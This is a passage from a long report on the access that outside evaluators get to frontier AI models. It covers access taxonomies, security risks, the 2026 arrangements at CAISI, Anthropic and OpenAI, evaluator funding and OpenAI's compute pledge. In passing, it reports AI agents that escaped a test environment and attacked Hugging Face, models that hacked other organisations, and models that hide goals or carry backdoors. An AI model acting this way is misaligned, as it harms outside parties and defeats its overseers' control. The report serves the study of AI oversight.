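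The more queries evaluators can run, the lower the failure rate they can rule out. If 300 representative queries produce no failures, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. With 3,000 such queries and no failures, the upper bound falls to about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 failures a day if users sent 10 million such requests daily (an assumed figure). A tight limit on usage can therefore make a long evaluation much less informative than its length suggests.

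More evaluators bring more kinds of expertise, although ten groups that run the same public test add little more than one would. Who selects them also matters, because a developer with a free choice can avoid its toughest critics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, notes that access remains at the developer's discretion and that some companies, including Google DeepMind, don't usually name the outside groups they work with. An outsider should also check what the groups use the access for. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. Defenders use a model to protect other systems, so their access may be valuable without showing how safe the model is.

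Freedom to publish determines whether an evaluation becomes a shared safety good. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four options: complete silence, a statement only that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The paper recommends that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Freedom to publish is also one of the hardest scales to observe. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public.

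### Competing definitions

Several groups have tried to turn these scales into a standard vocabulary. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard set minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever is being evaluated. The standard sensibly ties access to an evaluation's purpose, but it doesn't specify what access is sufficient for any given purpose.

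Charnock and colleagues are more specific. They describe model access, information and time separately, then combine them into three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with limited information. It includes versions without safeguards and the model's written-out reasoning.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and more detail about the company's own tests.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, along with detailed information on training data and safeguards.

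AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. The authors believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code. However, the code doesn't define the term that precisely, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

Other taxonomies use the same words for different things. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having a system's logs, instructions and records of tool use, but no access to the model's internals. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims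 Governance Now Demands* (2026) includes activations and gradients in grey-box access, and adds a "state-embedded" level for governments that can compel access by law. The public therefore learns very little from a company's announcement of "grey-box access" unless the company also lists what the evaluators could do.

The same paper uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a piece of evidence assumes and the access an independent checker can get. A rule has a large audit gap if it requires proof that a model has no hidden goals but accepts the results of conversations with the model as proof.

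### RUSI's study of security costs

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which RUSI published in May, is the most detailed public account of the security risks of giving access to AI models. The authors held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity and policy, some of whom later reviewed drafts. The study covers only closed models and leaves out access for regulators. Google, which has an obvious interest in the subject, supported the project, although the authors state that the views are not necessarily Google's.

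The study sorts access by what the evaluator can reach. Its main list has seven types:

- the model's answers to queries;
- its internals, to read;
- its internals, to change;
- its configuration, such as the standing instructions it receives;
- training and evaluation data;
- the tools and outside systems connected to it;
- the computing infrastructure it runs on.

The risk table has eight rows because it lists training data and evaluation data separately. For each row, the authors rate the danger of theft, reconstruction of the developer's methods, tampering, evasion of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords or keys, access that continues after it should have ended, and use of the model to cause harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the damage, "medium" that it makes the damage meaningfully easier, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited.

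The right to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access, rated high for tampering, evasion of safeguards, harmful use and lingering access. Reading the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Query access is among the safest types overall, but it still rates high for evasion of safeguards and medium for theft, because someone can train a copy on the model's answers. Even a developer that offers only queries therefore takes some risk, which it can eliminate only by refusing access.

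Hurel and colleagues grade these risks but don't put a price on them, though their list of protections suggests a way to start. It includes sealed computing environments, logs of what evaluators do, background checks, passwords that expire automatically and contract terms on destroying data. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures and shares responsibility with the evaluators for most of the procedures and all the contract terms. If two engineers who each cost $300,000 a year spend six months building a secure environment, it costs $300,000 in total, or $30,000 per group if ten groups use it. These figures are assumed, and they leave out the expected loss from a theft, which could be far larger and which nobody can estimate well.

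The evidence behind the ratings is also thin. The paper describes them as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, and few of its real cases involve evaluators. The closest is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in 2023. That is a good argument against handing out copies of the weights, but it has little bearing on tests run on the developer's own servers.

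### The case for limits and the reply to it

Developers have three main reasons to restrict access. The most obvious is the risk of theft, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture. The second is the risk of misuse, because a helpful-only model will assist a malicious evaluator as readily as an honest one, and a record of successful attacks on the safeguards would help criminals. The third is confidentiality. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and one who works on site will see things unrelated to the evaluation. Developers may also worry that outsiders will discover something embarrassing or unlawful, but that is a much weaker reason to restrict access.

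Supporters of deeper access reply that other industries solved similar problems long ago. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under professional rules and contracts. AI companies can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators only the access they need, and bring them on site for the most sensitive work. The companies already trust employees with the same secrets, and employees may be the greater risk because rivals regularly recruit them.

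The reply is convincing on theft of the weights, because the most useful tests don't require a copy. It is weaker on knowledge that evaluators would retain, such as how to get around a safeguard, because a secure server can't protect against that. Casper and colleagues also concede that, without outside legal backing, a company may have less control over an auditor than over its own staff. The protections also take staff time, and the people who could build them may be busy with the next release. A company may have a good reason to restrict access to knowledge that evaluators would retain, but if it allows only queries and cites the risk of theft, it should explain why it couldn't run deeper tests on its own servers.

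### Two companies compared

In a hypothetical example, Company A gives ten groups eight weeks of query access to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Company B gives two groups one week of access to its model's internals, including activations and gradients. Company A has supplied 80 group-weeks and Company B has supplied two.

For a test of dangerous knowledge, such as whether the model can guide someone through making a virus more harmful, Company A's contribution is larger. The evaluators mostly need to ask good questions and judge the answers. Ten groups can include virologists, chemists and security specialists, and eight weeks is long enough to write new questions and repeat the tests. Company B's two groups have only five working days, and access to activations won't help them judge whether a laboratory protocol is correct. The result might change if Company A left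 its safeguards on. Its ten groups could then spend much of their time recording refusals, while Company B's groups could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, if their access allowed it.

For a test of hidden goals, Company B's contribution is probably larger. A model that conceals a goal its developer didn't intend may give reassuring answers in every conversation, so 80 group-weeks of queries could produce a great deal of misleading evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only send queries. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that white-box methods can often detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) that black-box tests miss. Company B's evaluators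 therefore have a chance of finding a hidden goal, but Company B hasn't offered training data, which the successful team had, and the evaluators may well run out of time because a week is very short for this kind of work.

Now suppose that someone scores both companies from 0 to 10 on three of the scales and adds up the results.

| Assumed score | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 8 |
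| Duration | 8 | 1 |
| Number of groups | 10 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 20 | 11 |
| Total with depth counted three times | 24 | 27 |

Company A has the higher total with equal weights, but Company B does if depth counts three times. Neither total shows that each company is ahead for one purpose and behind for the other. With equal weights, Company B could also raise its total from 11 to 19, almost level with Company A, by inviting eight more groups to send queries, though this would add little to the search for hidden goals. Mixed cases are similarly hard to place in Charnock and colleagues' levels. Company B's access to internals belongs in AL3, but its single week is too short even for AL1.

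Adding the scores assumes that evaluators can trade one kind of access for another at a fixed rate. Goyal and colleagues tested whether such trades exist by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. Extra queries and computing helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. In tests of detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the models' internals brought most of the benefit, and deeper levels did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

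Charnock and colleagues had argued that the different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutes, since no amount of time or documentation makes some backdoors easy to find through queries. The experiments partly contradict this, because more queries or computing sometimes made up for less access. But the amount needed varied by task, so one set of weights can't be right for every task. The results are also preliminary. Two of the three tasks used small models that the researchers trained themselves, and better auditing methods could change how much extra querying or computing is needed.

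People who grade companies on access in public scorecards have to choose weights too. A more useful record would list each scale separately and name the question the evaluators were trying to answer. Company A's entry would read "dangerous knowledge: ten groups, eight weeks, queries with safeguards off", and Company B's "hidden goals: two groups, one week, activations and gradients". Both entries would also need details missing from the example: the start date, the usage limit, who chose the groups and what they were free to publish.

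## What access did outside evaluators get in 2026?

Outside evaluators examined AI companies under three main arrangements in 2026. US government testers had agreements with five developers, Anthropic gave six people from a nonprofit desks and laptops inside the company, and OpenAI signed up four organisations for pilot assessments. The arrangements differ in depth, timing, duration, staffing and freedom to publish, and some of these terms are still not public.

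### Government testing under CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated those to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI did not say what had changed.

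The fullest public account of the terms is a short notice from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, titled *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can test models before and after release, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Testing can also happen in classified environments, which presumably lets officials use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. The notice doesn't mention access to weights, activations or training data.

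CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of unreleased models. This cumulative total mostly or entirely reflects work from before the three new agreements. NIST did not break it down by developer or by whether the tests took place before or after release. If all the evaluations took place after August 2024, CAISI averaged about two a month, but a two-day check and a two-month study would each count as one evaluation.

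NIST also did not say how long each evaluation lasts, how many people work on it, whether it involves payment, or what CAISI may publish. The publication rules matter most for anyone counting shared safety goods, although a private finding can still lead a developer to fix its product, which is one of the agreements' stated aims.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but couldn't verify the final configuration of its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing, but the public had no independent confirmation of the released safeguards.

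### Company terms before October

Much of what is known about access to private companies comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had supplied both the final version and one without safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought (its written-out reasoning). METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post, so OpenAI could have kept an unwelcome result from being published.

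METR had more freedom in a joint exercise that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test internal models and see unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm from inside a developer. METR gave each company a private report. Each company could decide what unpublished evidence of its own METR was allowed to disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report.

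The next important case followed an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end, over three visits. That is at most 18 person-days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They got access to a great deal of evidence but not enough time to read it themselves. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI.)

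### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic said this access was roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

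The comparison with the risk teams is useful because "employee-level" access could mean a salesperson's access or a research engineer's. But outsiders don't know exactly what Anthropic's risk teams can see, so they can't check the claim. METR did not immediately comment to Reuters. Excluding model architecture could also matter for safety. For example, evaluators would want to know if a company changed a model's design so that it did less of its reasoning in readable text.

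Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. This is a large part of the value of working on site, because evaluators can request a document only if they know it exists, and an employee may mention one in casual conversation.

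Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted information. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during them.

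The reports give no end date for METR's access. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in The Blaze, described a separate September agreement as an eight-week partnership, with a possible extension, to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. METR has also continued to review Anthropic's published risk reports. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of the August report.

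METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, which is close to an employee's, so a scorecard that credited Anthropic with "several embedded evaluators" would be wrong. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said that afterwards it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

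### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company's list of what assessors might receive: intermediate versions of models (checkpoints), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the responsible staff. No single assessor is known to get everything on the list, because OpenAI decides access according to "what each evaluation needs".

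Apollo, which studies deception by AI systems, has the most detailed terms, which the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if they all work full-time. That is nearly 30 times the maximum time the Hugging Face investigators could have spent on site. Apollo's team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

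For this work Apollo gets selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, evaluation results and monitoring records. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that the access covers only the models, periods and questions OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

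Apollo will publish two reports, including their methods and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. A stricter rule applies to what staff tell Apollo in conversation, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo might confirm this from system records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, though readers may not learn what was withheld.

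METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, using checkpoints, records of what the model did and the output of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had already spent three weeks testing those systems, and published the results on 22 October.

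Transluce has six weeks to examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the main training are good enough. It can use unreleased models but can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internals, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi compared this to contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps to fix a training run isn't in a good position to judge it independently.

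### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, quoted researchers who thought OpenAI's November programme fell well short of that promise.

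Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

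thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment, and added an objection about its subject matter. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considered the main job of an embedded evaluator. This is a serious gap. An assessor can discover a great deal about one training run without learning whether managers ignored a warning about another.

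OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and that there was a process for getting a statement from the company about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

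Ahmad's point has some merit. Checkpoints and training data are hard for outsiders to get, and a team examining four defined claims may learn more about those claims than a team with general access would. The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because Altman had described the access himself and Anthropic had announced something much closer to that description a month earlier. The critics are right that the pilot, on its published terms, is narrower than what Altman promised. It may still grow to match his promise, and the plan for Transluce in 2027 is some evidence that OpenAI intends it to.

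The dispute became more personal because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees who had worked closely on the Hugging Face review. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the outside investigators' technical contact and wrote that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" an overpromise. Another, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for slightly better access during Balesni's last week at OpenAI, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised more.

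According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing the three employees was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI objected only to how they handled information or also to their contact with evaluators, because sharing information was part of the work. thezvi left open whether the dismissals were justified but thought they could discourage other staff from speaking openly. If so, the right to interview employees is less useful to evaluators than it appears.

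### Who pays the evaluators?

METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is about twice the total for The Alignment Project, at the exchange rate in OpenAI's grant announcement. Earlier, The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for joint work on evaluations (RAND, 2024).

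METR does not accept payment from developers for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* includes the Hugging Face investigation among these assessments, so OpenAI did not pay METR for about six days of on-site work by METR's staff or for the analysis that followed. METR does accept access and free tokens. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written, posting as elizabethbarnes, that several developers also gave METR free access for research when it was not evaluating their models.

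Free tokens for testing a company's own model are hardly a payment, because METR couldn't do the test without them, but tokens for general engineering can save METR money it would otherwise spend on software or staff. If METR used $1 million of such tokens in a year (an assumed figure) and would have bought half of them anyway, the developers would have saved it $500,000. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving funding from it. METR meets the funding condition if "funding" means cash. If it also includes in-kind support, METR's compliance depends on whether the tokens count as such support.

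METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes's post described METR as open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, with some limits. According to its current donation page, METR rules out gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But other kinds of donors can also have an interest in a developer's success.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR depends on philanthropies whose wealth includes Anthropic shares. The shares come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who said that his foundation holds all of them and that he does not personally benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the philanthropies Bass named, wrote that his organisation had not received the shares. Protos had not verified Bass's claim.

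Even if the funding link is real, it doesn't show that METR biased its findings. Bass called METR's reviews of Anthropic curiously positive, but in May 2026 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The review, which relied partly on unpublished material from Anthropic, is one good counterexample, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence, such as a reluctance to lose access. The clearest remedy would be for METR to publish the names of its large donors and any stakes they hold in the companies it assesses.

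Other evaluators do take money from developers. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid private consultants in some cases and that the payment did not depend on their findings. The available accounts of the November agreements don't mention what OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, if anything. Goodfire may also have a commercial connection to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion and was turned down, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi.

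If evaluators' pay doesn't depend on their findings, they lose the most direct incentive to please the client. They may still want to please the client so that they are hired again, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Unpaid evaluators have a weaker version of this incentive because, as critics told Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them.

### When is access a gift?

In an embedded evaluation, the company supplies access, computing, equipment and staff time to answer questions, while the evaluator supplies skilled labour, which may be scarcer. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* While six people are working at Anthropic, they can't work on another developer's models.

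Suppose donors fund six evaluators, who each cost $300,000 a year, to spend four months at a company, and the company provides $100,000 of computing, measured at cost, and $200,000 of staff time. The evaluators' labour costs $600,000, so the whole project costs $900,000. The company contributed $300,000 of that, and would overstate its contribution threefold if it claimed the full cost. Counting METR's $71 million among AI companies' contributions would be the same mistake on a larger scale.

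If the company paid the evaluators, its contribution would rise to $900,000, but the assessment would look less independent. Ranking companies by dollars would therefore reward the arrangement critics trust least. It is better to record separately who paid for the labour.

Access still counts as a contribution when evaluators do most of the work, because the work requires permission that only the company can give. But access alone produces nothing that others can use. If the company forbids publication, it has received free expert advice, and the donors who paid for the evaluators have subsidised its product testing.

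On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. OpenAI said the accord included a commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls", and that the November programme supported this commitment. Altman had already promised much of this earlier in September, so the promise, the accord and the programme should count as one contribution, not three.

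Additionality is the part of a contribution that would not have happened without the commitment being credited, and estimating it requires a comparison with earlier practice. METR had been testing OpenAI's models with the company since GPT-4 in 2023, so even without the accord, it would probably have run another round of queries before a release. The access that six Apollo researchers had to training data and checkpoints is much more likely to be additional. Under the CAISI agreements, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have given the government something new in May, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly continued an existing relationship on terms that are hard to compare.

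Observers disagree about how free OpenAI's choice was. thezvi wrote that no one was forcing the company to do anything. ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced the company to act, and reported that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Both can be partly true, since a company can respond to pressure without being legally required to. Access given under pressure still counts as voluntary, although it is weaker evidence of generosity.

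If a law or court order required a company to give evaluators 20 days of query access, those 20 days would count as compliance rather than a contribution. If the company gave them 40 days and access to activations as well, the extra 20 days and the activations would be its contribution. The findings could be just as useful to others in either case, so a record of shared safety goods should include the whole evaluation, even if a record of the company's contributions includes only the extra access.

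### The published terms side by side

The table treats a term as undisclosed if it is missing from NIST's notice or, for the company programmes, from the main published accounts of the agreements. It has no column for limits on how heavily evaluators can use the models, because that column would be almost empty.

| Arrangement | Depth | Timing | Duration | People | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
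| CAISI with five developers | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed; any access to internals undisclosed | Before and after release | Undisclosed | Staff from across government; number undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Announced in October 2026; not tied to a release | Undisclosed | Six | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
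| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report; access to models undisclosed | After the August 2026 report | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Covers training, testing and internal use | Four months | Six | Two reports; OpenAI can seek redactions; limits on using staff conversations |
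| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, behaviour records and monitoring records from one training run | Covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Findings after redaction of confidential information; detailed terms undisclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents; approved staff | Covers tests run after the main training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Undisclosed | No public results on internal-only models |
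| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own tools | During training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

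## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Former insiders say the company delivered a small fraction of that, but OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the 20 percent was a share of.

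OpenAI pledged the compute to its own researchers, not to outsiders, although it planned to share the results. But a company could word a pledge to outsiders the same way, and anyone measuring it would face the same problems.

### The wording

OpenAI stated the commitment twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July. At the top, the company announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans.

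Two other sentences in the announcement became important later. OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It also said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. Many people missed this limit. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. The pledge also won the company goodwill. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*,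 a commentary from the time, was deeply sceptical of the research plan but praised a "real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

### What the team reportedly received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Days later, Fortune magazine published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work all said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

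OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

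Five of the sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that person is right, Sutskever's loss of influence after the failed attempt can't be the only cause of the shortage.

The sources had a good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge how much each one knew about the budget. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't give its size.

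In an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. thezvi quoted the main passage in *OpenAI #16*.

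Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They don't give a source for that conversation in the quoted passage, but they quote Leike by name calling the team "a pretty effective retention tool". If he was right, OpenAI benefited from the pledge before delivering much compute.

| Claim | Who made it | Named? |
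|---|---|---|
| The team struggled for compute | Leike | Yes |
| Its budget never came close to 20 percent | Half a dozen people familiar with its work | No |
| OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity | The same people | No |
| Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent | One of those people | No |
| It received one to two percent of the company's compute | Four people who worked on the team or closely with it | No |
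| Most of its compute was on the worst chips | One researcher on the team | No |
| OpenAI is keeping the commitment | Altman and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer | Yes |

The team was small, and some of the people who spoke to Fortune in 2024 may also have spoken to The New Yorker two years later, so the two articles may have fewer than ten separate sources between them.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

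On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was actually dedicating if not.

Kwon replied on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years. Kwon described the commitment as at least 20 percent of the computing resources OpenAI had secured, and wrote that it had always been intended for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. He didn't say how much compute OpenAI had used so far. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving one.

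Altman repeated the point on 1 August in a post reproduced by NDTV. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". Unlike Kwon, he did not specify which computing resources the 20 percent was a share of, so his post could be read as promising a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

### How much is 20 percent?

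The following example uses assumed numbers to show how much the possible readings of the promise differ. The compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplies 100 units in the first year, and the company's total compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,562.5 | 2,537.5 | 100% |
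| 20 percent of the growing total | 20 | 50 | 125 | 312.5 | 507.5 | 20% |
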